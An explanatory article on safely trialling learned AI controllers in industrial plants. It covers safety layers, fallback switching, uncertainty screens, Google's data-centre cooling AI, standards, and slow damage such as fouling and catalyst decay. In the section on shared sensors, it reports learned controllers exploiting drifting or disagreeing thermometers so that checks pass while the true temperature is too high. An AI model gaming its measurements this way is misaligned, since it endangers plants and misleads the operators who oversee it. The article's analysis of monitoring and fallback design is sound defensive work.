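Recent hardware trials mostly involve machines on which a bad setting shows up quickly. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) tuned a steering controller on an Opel Astra, using a related method that relies on the limit L but not on the bound on complexity. The researchers first tuned one parameter over 15 trials, starting from a cautious value, and the best result was 70 percent better than the initial one. They then chose a new safe set and tuned all three parameters, which improved the result by about another 28 percent. They report no safety violations, and the test copilot could inspect the plots while the car was driving.

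*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) started from the manufacturer's controller on a robot arm and compared SafeOpt with a faster algorithm, which enlarged the safe set and improved performance sooner. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), the algorithm began with one safe setting for a pendulum and expanded the safe set over 20 trials. It optimised the pendulum's balance and treated the angle limits as separate safety quantities, whereas the original SafeOpt uses one quantity for both performance and safety.

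Accelerator teams use simpler limits as well. *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering* (2026) describes a system at ISAC, a Canadian accelerator facility, that never adjusts the radiofrequency cavities and cannot bypass the safety system. A physics model sets the beam optics, and Bayesian optimisation handles only the steering. The system needed up to four to six times fewer steps than a fully Bayesian version. Limiting what the optimiser can adjust can therefore speed up a search if something else sets the remaining equipment well. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes a tool at SuperKEKB, a Japanese collider, that limits an outcome instead. It must keep stray radiation from beam injection below a threshold, because too much can force the machine to dump the beam.

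Leon and colleagues reduced particle losses at the end of the Los Alamos accelerator by about 25 percent. They limited each step to 0.2 units, so a setting needed more than 15 steps to reach the edge of the range covered by the simulations. In simulation, standard Bayesian optimisation made much larger jumps, and gradually tightening the step limit helped the search converge when conditions drifted. The trials on the accelerator combined step limits with simulated data, old records and a second optimiser that tracks drift, so the 25 percent reduction can't be credited to the limits alone.

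*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) describes a process more like a plant, three connected tanks whose water levels had to stay between 45 and 87 percent. With a safety layer, the levels stayed within those limits for five rounds of exploration lasting about 2,000 seconds. Without it, one level briefly fell to 44.8 percent, but dropping 0.2 points below the limit is weak evidence that the layer was necessary.

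Time is the main obstacle to using these methods against slow damage. Twenty trials of a pendulum fit into an afternoon, but if each trial has to last four months so that silt can build up, twenty take nearly seven years.

### When a smaller limit does more harm

Moving halfway to a new setting can carry more than half the risk of moving all the way, though engineers tend to assume otherwise. The boiler with too little air is one example, and vibration is another. A large fan may run smoothly at 100 and 70 percent speed but shake badly at 85 percent, where its speed matches a natural frequency of its supports. If the learned controller proposes 70 percent and the limit is 85, clipping holds the fan at the worst speed for hours, whereas without the limit it would have passed through that speed in seconds. The envelope needs to exclude a band around 85 percent, and the software needs a rule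 for which side of the band to choose.

A tight limit can also increase the total damage a trial does before it gives an answer. Suppose a shift of 2 has a third of the effect on cost that a shift of 6 has. Measuring the smaller effect with the same relative precision then takes nine times as many days. If daily damage is also proportional to the shift, the smaller trial does a third of the damage per day but three times as much in total. The result reverses if daily damage grows with the cube of the shift. The smaller trial then does 27 times less damage per day and a third as much in total. Engineers therefore need some idea of how damage grows with the shift before they can say which limit is safer.

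### San Onofre's 70 percent proposal

A dispute at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California shows how people argue about a restricted trial when the main worry is wear. The dispute did not involve AI. The plant's owner, Southern California Edison, had replaced the steam generators of two reactors, Units 2 and 3. In a steam generator, hot, radioactive water flows through thousands of thin U-shaped tubes and boils the clean water outside them.

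A tube in Unit 3 began to leak on 31 January 2012, less than a year after the unit returned to full power. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2013) gives Edison's account of the damage. In each of the unit's two steam generators, more than 150 of the 9,727 tubes had worn against their neighbours, and more than 100 had lost at least 35 percent of their wall thickness. Fast, dry steam had made the tubes vibrate in a direction in which their supports held them too loosely. The industry had never seen this kind of wear in a U-tube steam generator.

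Unit 2 had the same design, but only one pair of its tubes showed such wear. Edison proposed to run it at no more than 70 percent power and to shut it down for inspection within 150 days of operation.

Dietrich (2012), Edison's chief nuclear officer, set out the owner's case in *Confirmatory Action Letter*. At 70 percent power, the steam would be slower and wetter, within the range in which similar steam generators had run successfully. Edison had plugged the two worn tubes and others that seemed vulnerable, and it promised better leak detection and vibration monitoring. Three outside companies assessed the plan by different methods, and each concluded that the tubes would last beyond the 150 days. Southern California Edison (2012) told the regulator that five months was much shorter than the analysis allowed and that it would inspect every tube afterwards.

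The environmental group Friends of the Earth argued that a restart under these conditions would change the plant's licence and so required a public hearing. In *FoE NRDC Comments on Proposed NSHC Det for LAR 263*, it and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) later opposed a proposed finding that operation at 70 percent posed no significant hazard. In technical comments, the two groups pointed out that Edison's licence request proposed lower power and an earlier inspection but no physical changes to the plant. Unit 2 would have kept the type of supports that had allowed the vibration in Unit 3.

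The licensing board, a panel of judges independent of the regulator's staff, ruled on 13 May 2013 that the restart process amounted to a licence amendment and that the public could ask for a hearing. One reason was that the licence required the tubes to stay sound over the full range of normal operation, up to 100 percent power. Another was that the restart would be a "test or experiment", since Edison's explanation of how to prevent the wear was "not yet supported by actual experience". The board noted that the theory had wrongly predicted this vibration in other steam generators. That error is on the cautious side, but it suggests that nobody knew exactly which conditions would cause the vibration. The board also cited Edison's own analysis, which found that the supports wear and hold the tubes less well over time, so vibration could start where there had been none.

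The board ruled on the right to a hearing and did not decide whether running at 70 percent was safe. The plan had strengths as a way of limiting harm. The board itself said the 150-day period was chosen so that, if the calculations were wrong, the wear would probably not go far enough to make a tube fail.

The plan was weaker as a test of the explanation. Unit 2 had already run for 20.6 months, at up to full power, with almost no wear between tubes. A clean inspection after another five months at 70 percent could have meant that the lower power prevented the vibration, or that Unit 2's supports were still tight enough to prevent it at any power. Heavy wear would have been much more informative, because it would have shown that 70 percent was not low enough to prevent the vibration. Neither result would have shown whether the supports would hold for another ten years.

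Edison announced on 7 June 2013 that it would not restart either reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then cancelled the board's ruling because there was nothing left to decide, and its *Memorandum and Order* (2013) takes no position on whether the board was right. Unit 2 never ran at 70 percent under the plan, so the inspection that would have tested Edison's calculations did not take place.

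## Safety layers beneath the controller

An operating envelope protects a plant only while the software that enforces it works and the sensors that feed it read correctly. Plants therefore keep several more layers between a bad command and an accident. Suppose a learned controller sets the steam flow to a hypothetical reactor that normally runs at 8 bar:

| Layer | What triggers it | What it does | What it may share with the learned controller |
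| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command check | A proposed setting outside the permitted range | Rejects or replaces the setting | Sensor readings, computer, list of limits |
| Alarm | Pressure of 9 bar | Calls an operator, who has to act | Pressure transmitter, network, screens |
| Fallback controller | A plant state or fault that the learned controller shouldn't handle | Takes over the settings | Sensors, network, valves |
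| Interlock | A dangerous combination, such as steam on with the stirrer stopped | Keeps the steam valve shut | Often the ordinary control hardware |
| Safety instrumented system | 10 bar on its own transmitter | Closes its own steam valve | Ideally nothing, in practice perhaps a power supply |
| Relief valve | 11 bar pushing against a spring | Vents the reactor | No sensors or software |

The alarm is the weakest of these layers because it depends on a person, and a trial can weaken it further. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to more mistakes.

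The relief valve works without a signal, but engineers sized it for a particular worst case. If the learned controller increases profit by running 20 percent more material through the reactor, an upset may produce more vapour than the valve can release.

### More demands on the same layer

Engineers call it a demand when something goes wrong and a safety layer has to act. If the layer's own failures are unrelated to the cause of the demand, then

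accident frequency = demand frequency × probability that the layer fails when called

Suppose the pressure reaches the trip point once in ten years under the existing controller, and the safety instrumented system fails on one in a hundred of those occasions. Accidents then happen at a rate of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or once in a thousand years. Suppose the learned controller runs the reactor nearer its limit to make more product, so the pressure reaches the trip point every other year. The accident rate rises fivefold to 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year, or once in 200 years, even though the safety system hasn't changed. To get back to 0.001, the owners would need a safety system that fails only once in every 500 times it is needed.

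A small rise in normal pressure can multiply the demands on the safety layers. If pressure excursions become rarer by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every extra 0.2 bar in size, raising the normal pressure by 0.32 bar multiplies the demands by e^(0.32/0.2), or about five. Steadier control reduces demands. If the learned controller also made the excursions a quarter smaller, demands would fall to about 0.03 a year despite the higher pressure. Running closer to a limit is therefore not always more dangerous, and engineers have to measure the excursions as well as the average pressure.

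The failure probability can change during a trial too. A shutdown valve that sticks once in 50 years and is tested every year stays stuck for half a year on average before a test reveals the fault, so it is out of action 0.5/50 = 1 percent of the time. If the plant skips one annual test to avoid interrupting the trial, the average over the two years rises to 2 percent, and the learned controller's accident rate doubles to 0.01 a year.

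Trials are too short to measure the demand rate directly. Even at 0.5 demands a year, there is an 88 percent chance that none will occur in a three-month trial. Milder events are more useful. If the learned controller sets off 20 high-pressure alarms and the incumbent sets off 4 in the same number of hours, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in 500 trials, provided the alarms are independent. Alarms often come in bursts, which weakens the evidence. If the same share of alarms leads to demands under both controllers, the demand rate has risen about fivefold.

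*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), which reproduces an international technical report, sorts AI by how it affects safety functions. Usage Level D covers AI that has no effect on them because it is sufficiently separated. Level C covers AI that affects them indirectly, such as by raising or lowering the demand rate on a safety system. A learned controller kept separate from all safety hardware therefore still belongs in Level C if it changes how often the pressure reaches 10 bar and places a demand on the safety system.

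### When layers fail together

Two layers are independent if the failure of one does not make the other more likely to fail. If two independent layers each fail 1 time in 100, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. If 5 percent of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about 6 times in 10,000, and the shared cause accounts for 5 of those 6.

Several ordinary arrangements break independence:

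- An alarm and a shutdown system read the same pressure transmitter. If it sticks at 8 bar, neither responds. Two transmitters on one blocked connecting tube are no better.
- The shutdown system gets its readings over the network that carries the learned controller's commands. One broken network switch can then cut off both, and an intruder who gets in through the AI's connection may reach both.
- One technician calibrates every transmitter on the same morning with the same faulty gauge.
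- The same manager writes the limits for the learned controller and for the system that checks it, and forgets the same limit twice.

If the learned controller and the safety system share a sensor, a single fault can both create a demand on the safety system and prevent it from responding. Suppose both read one transmitter, which sticks at a low value once in 50 years. The controller keeps adding steam to raise the reading, and the safety system does not trip because its reading is also low. Its probability of failure is therefore 1 for this fault, instead of 0.01. If the fault accounts for 0.02 of the 0.5 demands a year, the accident rate is 0.48 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1, or about 0.025 a year. This is five times the 0.005 a year obtained by multiplying 0.5 by 0.01.

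Sharing sensors between the controller and its safety check is even riskier when the controller optimises. If a thermometer drifts low, a learned controller that saves energy by running warm will exploit the error, which a fixed rule would not do. The controller in the Trane trials similarly exploited a disagreement between two thermometers. A check that reads the same faulty thermometer as the controller will always pass, even when the true temperature is too high.

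### Switching while the fallback can still recover

A fallback controller is useful only if it takes over early enough. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. It pairs a complicated high-performance controller with a simple, trusted one, and a decision module switches control of the plant between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which takes over an aircraft and performs a fixed manoeuvre, a roll and then a pull, to keep it from hitting the ground. The untrusted controller in such a design may be a neural network or a human pilot.

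*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the switching rule using two sets of states. A state is admissible if it breaks no limit, and recoverable if the trusted controller can keep the plant within its limits from then on. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because no driver could stop in time. The decision module therefore has to switch to the trusted controller before the plant leaves the recoverable region. A common rule shrinks that region by the furthest the plant's state could move before the next check, and switches as soon as the plant is outside the smaller region.

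Suppose the level in a tank must not exceed 100 cm and can rise by at most 4 cm a minute. The fallback controller opens a drain, which takes three minutes to stop the rise. With the drain shut, the recoverable region therefore ends at 100 − 3 × 4 = 88 cm. If the module checks the level every five minutes, the level could rise by another 20 cm between checks, so the module must switch at

100 − 3 × 4 − 5 × 4 = 68 cm

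With a check every minute, the switching level is 84 cm, and the learned controller gains 16 cm of working room without any improvement to the controller itself.

The rule assumes the worst possible action, but the module could instead predict the effect of the action the learned controller has proposed. If that action raises the level by only 1 cm a minute, it is acceptable up to 83 cm even with five-minute checks, provided the prediction is right. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes conditions of this kind, which look one control period ahead and take little computing. It concludes that any switching rule is limited by how well engineers have worked out the recoverable region. A region that is too small can prevent a trial from testing the new strategy, for example if the strategy depends on running the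 tank at 80 cm but the module switches at 68 cm.

The recoverable region can also change after engineers have calculated it. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, point out that a physical failure may alter the plant's behaviour so that the original Simplex design no longer fits. If silt clogs the drain and it takes six minutes to stop the rise, the region ends at 76 cm, but the module still uses 88 cm as the limit. It may then let the level reach 88 cm before switching, and the level will go on rising to 112 cm. In this way, a strategy that slowly fouls the plant can weaken the fallback meant to protect the plant from it. Practice handovers at a safe level during the trial would show whether the fallback still responds as quickly as the engineers assumed when they calculated the region.

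After a switch, somebody has to decide whether the learned controller may return. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note that the trusted controller keeps control permanently in the traditional design. Their version can hand control back, and it retrains the neural controller while the system runs so that it proposes fewer unsafe actions. For a plant trial, the handback level should be well below the switching level, say 50 cm instead of 68 cm. Otherwise, the two controllers may alternate every few minutes. Retraining after each switch, like the model changes at Yokkaichi, makes earlier trial results less relevant.

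### Rejecting actions with uncertain results

A learned controller can also screen its own proposals by how sure it is of their effects. The cooling controller of Luo and colleagues used ten neural networks to predict every measurement that had a limit. For an upper limit, it kept an action only if

mean + α × standard deviation ≤ limit

The mean and standard deviation are those of the ten predictions, and α sets how cautious the check is. They used α = 1. If the water temperature limit is 45 °F and the predictions average 44.2 °F, the action passes when their standard deviation is 0.5 °F (44.2 + 0.5 = 44.7) and fails when it is 1.0 °F (44.2 + 1.0 = 45.2).

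The controller applied a similar penalty to its energy predictions, so an uncertain saving counted for less than a sure one. In 5 percent of decisions, about 14 a day, it instead favoured actions whose energy use was uncertain but promising, to learn about them. The limits on measurements still applied to these experiments.

Even if the errors follow a normal distribution and the standard deviation is right, an action that only just passes with α = 1 has a 16 percent chance of exceeding the limit. With α = 2 the chance is 2.3 percent. Searching for energy savings raises the risk. Suppose 100 candidate actions would each exceed the limit by one standard deviation. Each has a 2.3 percent chance of passing at α = 1, so if their errors are independent, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one passes. The controller is then likely to choose that action, because warmer water takes less energy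 to make. Similar actions tend to share their errors, which lowers the 90 percent, but the controller of Luo and colleagues scored up to 100,000 candidates at a time.

A more serious weakness is that the standard deviation measures how much the networks disagree, and they can all be wrong in the same way:

prediction = true value + shared error + individual error

The standard deviation reflects only errors that differ between the networks. The ten networks had the same design and training data, but differed in their random starting weights and the order in which they received the data. Suppose all ten ignore how many chillers are running, the kind of fault that the sensitivity tests exposed. For one chiller at a load of 800 tons, they predict 44.0 °F with a standard deviation of 0.2 °F, so the action passes at 44.2 °F, but the water actually reaches 50 °F. Engineers would have needed an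 α above 5 to block the action, and a value that high would have prevented the controller from doing almost anything.

A simple heat balance would help, unlike more networks of the same kind, because a chiller with a capacity of 500 tons can't supply 800. The Bureau of Indian Standards text makes the same general recommendation, to combine redundancy with diversity in training data, sensors, problem formulations and development teams. It also warns that classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, often fail silently by giving a wrong answer with high confidence.

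The screen does not check the objective. In the river-water plant, ten networks may all correctly predict the slow pump's electricity use to within 1 kW, but their agreement is not evidence about silt, which none of them predicts. The screen may even make a harmful strategy look safer over time. In the first week it rejects 80 percent speed because the networks have no data there. After a month of experiments, the standard deviation of their predictions has fallen and the screen allows that speed, whether or not the exchanger is filling with silt.

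### Google's data centres

The best-known system with many of these layers ran the cooling in Google's data centres. In 2016 Google and its subsidiary DeepMind built a program that recommended cooling settings. Operators learned from it, for example, that spreading the cooling load over more machines can save energy. But they found that carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much work, and they asked whether the plant could get similar savings without it.

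By August 2018, when Gamble and Gao described the next version, the program was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions, and sent the best permitted ones from the cloud to the local control system. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

1. The program estimates its uncertainty and discards actions in which it has low confidence.
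2. The cloud software checks each action against the operators' limits, and the local control system checks it again against its own.
3. The cloud and the data centre stay in constant communication.
4. Software monitors the plant continuously for broken limits.
5. If the AI breaks a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state.
6. The transfer is gradual, to avoid sudden changes.
7. The old rules remain available as a backup.
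8. Operators can override the AI at any time.

The eight layers aren't independent, so multiplying their failure probabilities wouldn't give the probability that they all fail. The automatic transfer can't start unless the monitoring detects a limit violation, so if the monitoring misses one violation in ten, the transfer misses at least that many. The double check is stronger because a software fault or corrupted message in the cloud won't necessarily affect the local system. Gamble and Gao don't say whether the two checks use separate sensors.

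Google also set the limits narrower than it had to, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen them as the technology matured. The controller's surprising strategy of using colder water in winter stayed within these limits, so a restricted envelope can still allow some unfamiliar strategies.

The improvement over the historical baseline grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later, while the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the growth to the extra data. The measure was electricity per unit of cooling, which corrects for changes in the amount of cooling but not for weather, maintenance or repairs. The nine months ran from September to July, so they included a winter, when cold air reduces the electricity needed for cooling. The published graph shows a trailing twelve-month average, which should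 even out the seasons once it covers twelve months of direct control, but at launch it covered none. The measure also leaves out wear and any water that the cooling towers evaporate. Without a concurrent comparison, the AI's share of the 30 percent is unknown.

The main technical account since then is the 2022 paper by Luo and colleagues, who describe their core algorithm as similar to the one used in the data centres. It reports no new data-centre results, so it does not show how much of the 30 percent saving came from the AI or what happened to the planned wider limits. The 9 and 13 percent savings in its alternating trials came from sites with several chillers to coordinate and a cooling demand that changed with the number of people in the buildings. Demand in a data centre is fairly stable, so the gap between those figures and 30 percent may come from differences between the plants as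 well as from the fairer comparison.

### Which controller pays for an intervention

A good fallback controller can make a bad learned controller look better than it is. Suppose each controller gets 1,000 hours in an alternating trial, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard. The incumbent uses an average of 600 kW in the easy hours and 800 kW in the hard ones. The learned controller uses 540 kW in the easy hours but leaves its limits whenever conditions get hard. The fallback then takes over and uses 900 kW, because it first has to correct the state that the learned controller left behind. The saving depends on who pays for those 100 hours:

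| Treatment of the fallback hours | Learned controller | Incumbent | Apparent saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as incumbent hours, since the old rules were running | 540 kW | 645 kW | 16% |
| Leave them out | 540 kW | 620 kW | 13% |
| Count them against the learned controller | 576 kW | 620 kW | 7% |

Only the last row gives the answer to the owners' question, because a plant that adopts the learned controller will also get the interventions that come with it. Comparing hours with the same weather would reduce the 13 percent to 10 percent, but the comparison would still leave out the difficult hours.

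Luo and colleagues don't say how they counted the hours after their controller lost control. If they treated a failure as a handover, the two hours of data they discarded at each handover included the start of the recovery. A few short failures would barely affect three months of data, but readers can't check how many there were.

If a trial ends with no broken limits, the controller may never have proposed anything dangerous, or its command check may have stopped 300 dangerous proposals. Engineers should therefore count every rejected command, alarm, operator takeover, switch to the fallback and safety trip, and record its cause, duration and consequences. These consequences can range from none, for a rejected command, to a day's lost production, for a trip. The count should include takeovers by nervous operators, because nobody can know whether the controller would have coped.

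For a fair comparison, the existing controller's commands have to pass through the same checks as the AI controller's. In the cooling trials, the old rules also sometimes broke the new limits, partly because some of the limits were too tight. Without that comparison, Luo and colleagues could have blamed their controller for faults in the limits. An intervention by the safety layer still counts in the score for the version tested, but engineers can use its recorded cause to decide whether to fix the controller or the limit.

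### Standards and guidance

The main standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries is IEC 61511. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2026) sells a February 2026 set of the whole series, but its requirements are still those of the 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment. The second edition of the parent standard, IEC 61508, remains in force, and the third is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, cites the 2005 accident at the Buncefield fuel depot in England as confirmation that most users had misread, misapplied or ignored some of the basic requirements.

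A learned controller that stays outside the safety system doesn't require a new standard for that system, but engineers need to recheck how reliable the system must be. They set the original requirement partly from the demand rate under the existing controller, and a fivefold rise in that rate makes that requirement out of date. IEC (2016) notes that the guidance on setting reliability levels may also be applied to protecting equipment, so a plant could use the same methods to specify a shutdown that protects a heat exchanger instead of people.

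Standards for AI inside safety functions are less settled. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the report that the Indian edition reproduces, is still current. It notes that mature safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. It identifies no adequate way to reduce the risk from AI that engineers can't develop and review under existing standards and whose required safety properties they can't show by other methods. It suggests that engineers combine AI with a simpler non-AI backup, such as another controller or a power cutoff. Cutting the power may be the wrong choice in a chemical plant, since a reactor that loses its cooling pump can overheat.

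A more demanding successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the specification's first part will set requirements, including for non-AI safety functions that guard an AI system. Plant trials usually use this arrangement. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

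The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, but it addresses plant owners more directly. CISA and its partners ask owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual control, and log the AI's decisions under its own identity. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. They warn that operators who rely on AI lose the manual skills they need when it fails, which would weaken operators as a safety layer.

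Two of the guidance's recommendations conflict with direct control. The first is to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Nobody could approve thousands of settings a day, so the owners would have to rely on people who supervise and can intervene, and the guidance warns that problems can escalate before operators notice. The second is to push data out of the plant's network without giving the AI lasting access back in. That works for shadow mode and for advice on a separate screen, but a cloud controller like Google's has to send commands back in, and any connection that allows this could also let an attacker in. Running the learned controller on a computer inside the plant removes the need for that connection, but puts the computer closer to the equipment that must stay independent for the other layers to work.

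## Fouling and catalyst decay

None of these safety layers reacts to a heat exchanger that fouls over a year, even though fouling increases fuel use, reduces output and brings the next shutdown forward. Catalysts also decay gradually. Cleaning a heat exchanger or replacing a catalyst reverses some of the damage, which makes trials harder to interpret.

### How deposits build up

An exchanger's heat-transfer coefficient, U, is the heat that passes through each square metre of its surface per degree of temperature difference. A deposit adds a resistance R:

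1/U = 1/U₀ + R

U₀ is the coefficient when the exchanger is clean. If U₀ is 500 W/m²K and R is 0.0004 m²K/W, then 1/U is 0.0020 + 0.0004 = 0.0024, and U is about 417 W/m²K. The exchanger has lost 17 percent of its heat transfer.

The river-water example assumed that deposits build at a steady rate, but many level off. Casolo (2026), in *Classical heat exchanger fouling-resistance laws as first-moment identities of additive stochastic deposition*, sets out the usual model of this, by Kern and Seaton. Material arrives at a constant rate m, and the flow carries away a fraction ψ of the deposit per unit of time:

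R(t) = (m/ψ)·(1 − e^(−ψt))

For suspended particles, m is proportional to the speed of the water and ψ to its square. Slowing the water to 80 percent therefore cuts the initial rate of fouling by 20 percent but raises the final resistance by 25 percent. Suppose that at full speed the resistance levels off at 0.0004 with a time constant of 100 days:

| Day | R at full speed (units of 0.0001) | R at 80 percent speed |
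| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| 90 | 2.37 | 2.19 |
| 157 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| 365 | 3.90 | 4.52 |
| Final | 4.00 | 5.00 |

If the silt follows this model, any trial shorter than five months will suggest that slow pumping keeps the exchanger cleaner.

Old records from the incumbent controller can't show why fouling levels off. Casolo proves that steady erosion, occasional loss of whole patches, and a surface that fills up can all produce the same average curve. Slower water raises the final resistance if erosion causes the levelling off, but it may make no difference if the surface has run out of places where silt can stick. Engineers have to compare fouling at different water speeds to identify the cause.

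They also need precise measurements. In Casolo's example, an exchanger loses 0.4 percent of its heat-transfer coefficient, U, every three days. A 1 percent random error in U is then as large as the loss from a week of fouling, and a 5 percent error is as large as the loss from more than a month.

### Crude oil and the fouling threshold

Refineries preheat crude oil in a series of exchangers, and in the hotter ones chemical reactions in the oil leave deposits on the tubes. Wilson, Ishiyama and Polley, in *Twenty years of Ebert and Panchal*, review the best-known model of this process, which Ebert and Panchal introduced in 1995:

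dR/dt = a·Re^b·e^(−E / (R_g·T_f)) − c·τ_w

The first term is deposition. Re is the Reynolds number, which rises with the speed of the oil, and b is −0.88, so faster oil deposits less. T_f is the temperature in kelvin of the oil film next to the wall, R_g is the gas constant, and E is the activation energy, which sets how strongly heat speeds up the reaction. The second term is suppression by the oil's drag on the wall, τ_w, which is roughly proportional to the square of the speed. If suppression is at least as large as deposition, the model predicts no fouling. The constants a, b, c and E are fitted to data.

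The following table uses the original constants. Its first row has the conditions that Wilson and colleagues treat as typical of a preheater, with oil at 2 metres per second and a film temperature of 230 °C. Rates are in units of 10⁻⁷ m²K/W per hour:

| Oil speed | Film temperature | Deposition | Suppression | Time until R = 0.0004 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 230 °C | 4.9 | 10.4 | never |
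| 100% | 240 °C | 6.8 | 10.4 | never |
| 80% | 230 °C | 6.0 | 6.7 | never |
| 80% | 240 °C | 8.2 | 6.7 | 107 days |

An engineer who tested lower oil speed and higher temperature separately would find each harmless, but a controller that saves energy could easily produce both at once. Pumping the oil more slowly saves power but cools the wall less, so the film gets hotter. Recovering more heat from a hot product stream saves furnace fuel but also heats the wall.

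The table illustrates the model and doesn't predict what would happen in a particular refinery. Ebert and Panchal fitted data from hotter conditions in which the oil was coking, and found an activation energy of 68 kJ/mol. Fits of a later version to refinery data gave 21 to 48 kJ/mol. When Wilson and colleagues applied 13 such fits to one set of conditions, three predicted no fouling and the rest gave a wide range of rates. The directions of the temperature and flow speed effects are better established. *Development of a Model for the Prediction of Fouling in Heat Exchangers* reports that fouling rates in crude oil rise with wall temperature and fall with flow speed. Slower flow therefore speeds up early fouling in this model but slows it in the silt model, so engineers need to know what kind of deposit they have.

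Researchers also disagree about whether fast flow removes an existing deposit or only stops a new one from forming. Wilson and colleagues knew of no systematic study that had demonstrated removal in crude oil, but Crittenden (2021) describes stirred-cell tests in which the fouling resistance falls after the surface cools or the stirrer speeds up. If fast flow doesn't remove the deposit, a month of slow flow costs the owners money until the next cleaning, even if they go back to the old controller as soon as the month ends.

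### How long real fouling takes

Luna (2021) describes a steam-heated reboiler, an exchanger that boils liquid for a distillation column, in which fouling began only after about 200 days. A three-month trial that started with a clean reboiler would probably have found no fouling under any controller. After about 280 days, the operators halved the dose of a chemical meant to prevent deposits, and after about 380 days they stopped adding it. The fouling rate did not change. Deposits were already growing by then, so a harmful effect could have shown up. The same changes in the first 200 days would have been much less informative.

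Jackowski (2021), in *Industrial Perspective on Fouling Research*, compares deposits from two refinery exchangers and a laboratory rig. The refinery deposits built up over three years and one year, and the laboratory deposit took a day and a half. It formed this quickly because the rig's wall was at 380 °C, compared with at most 310 and 200 °C in the refineries, and there was no drag from the flow. Such a test can be used to compare different oils but not to determine how pump speed affects fouling.

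Some equipment fouls on two time scales. *Forecasting Industrial Aging Processes with Machine Learning Methods* (Bogojeski, Sauer and colleagues, 2020) studies a BASF reactor in which coke, a carbon deposit, blocks the gas flow through the catalyst. Operators burn off the coke every 4 to 7 days, but some remains each time, and they have to replace the whole catalyst bed every 6 to 24 months. A three-month trial would cover at least a dozen burn-offs but might not include a catalyst replacement.

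### Catalysts and temperature

A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction, but it gradually loses this ability. *Heterogeneous Catalyst Deactivation and Regeneration* (Argyle and Bartholomew, 2015) defines a catalyst's activity as the reaction rate at a given time divided by the rate at the start. It lists six causes of decay, including poisoning by impurities, carbon deposits, and sintering, in which heat makes the active particles merge and lose surface area. Lifetimes range from seconds for catalysts that crack oil to 5 or 10 years in ammonia plants. Units that treat oil with hydrogen get new catalyst every two to five years (Dyke, *Hydroprocessing catalyst reload and restart best practices*).

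In the simplest model, activity falls exponentially, and the decay rate k rises with temperature:

a(t) = e^(−kt), with k proportional to e^(−E_d / (R_g·T))

E_d is the activation energy of the decay. If it is 150 kJ/mol, raising the temperature from 650 to 660 K multiplies k by about 1.5 and shortens a catalyst's life from 24 months to about 16. If that life ends when activity falls to 60 percent, activity after a three-month trial is 94 percent at the lower temperature and 91 percent at the higher one. The trial would therefore show a difference of only three percentage points, even though the catalyst would lose a third of its life.

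A controller can have this effect without targeting the temperature. Compressors that recirculate hydrogen through a reactor use electricity, so a controller that minimises electricity use may slow them down. According to material from AFPM, a trade association of American refiners, with less hydrogen, operators have to raise the temperature to compensate, and the catalyst fouls faster.

Some catalyst damage is fast, and some is reversible. Argyle and Bartholomew note that cracking catalysts poisoned by nitrogen compounds recover within hours or days once the source is removed, whereas sulphur poisoning of most metal catalysts is practically irreversible. When a plant makes hydrogen by reacting hydrocarbons with steam, too little steam can cause carbon filaments to form, which can plug and crush the catalyst within hours. A controller that saves steam could therefore ruin the catalyst on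 the first day of a trial, so its operating envelope needs a firm lower limit on the ratio of steam to hydrocarbon.

### Constant output hides the decay

Most plants have a production target, so operators or controllers raise the reactor temperature as the catalyst weakens. Suppose output is proportional to the reaction rate, the main reaction has an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol, and the catalyst is the one that would last 24 months at a steady 650 K:

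| Month | Output | Catalyst activity | Reactor temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 650 K |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 652 K |
| 6 | 100% | 87% | 655 K |
| 12 | 100% | 72% | 662 K |
| 17 | 100% | 59% | 669 K |

Raising the temperature to compensate for catalyst decay keeps output normal for 17 months, so output alone doesn't reveal the decay. The rising temperature also speeds up the decay, shortening the catalyst's life from 24 months to about 17. The temperature climbs by less than 1 K a month at first and by about 1.5 K a month near the end. Layton (2025), in *Maximise utilisation of high-activity hydrotreating catalysts*, reports that some commercial units have needed temperature increases of more than 1 °C a month, which can shorten a run by several months.

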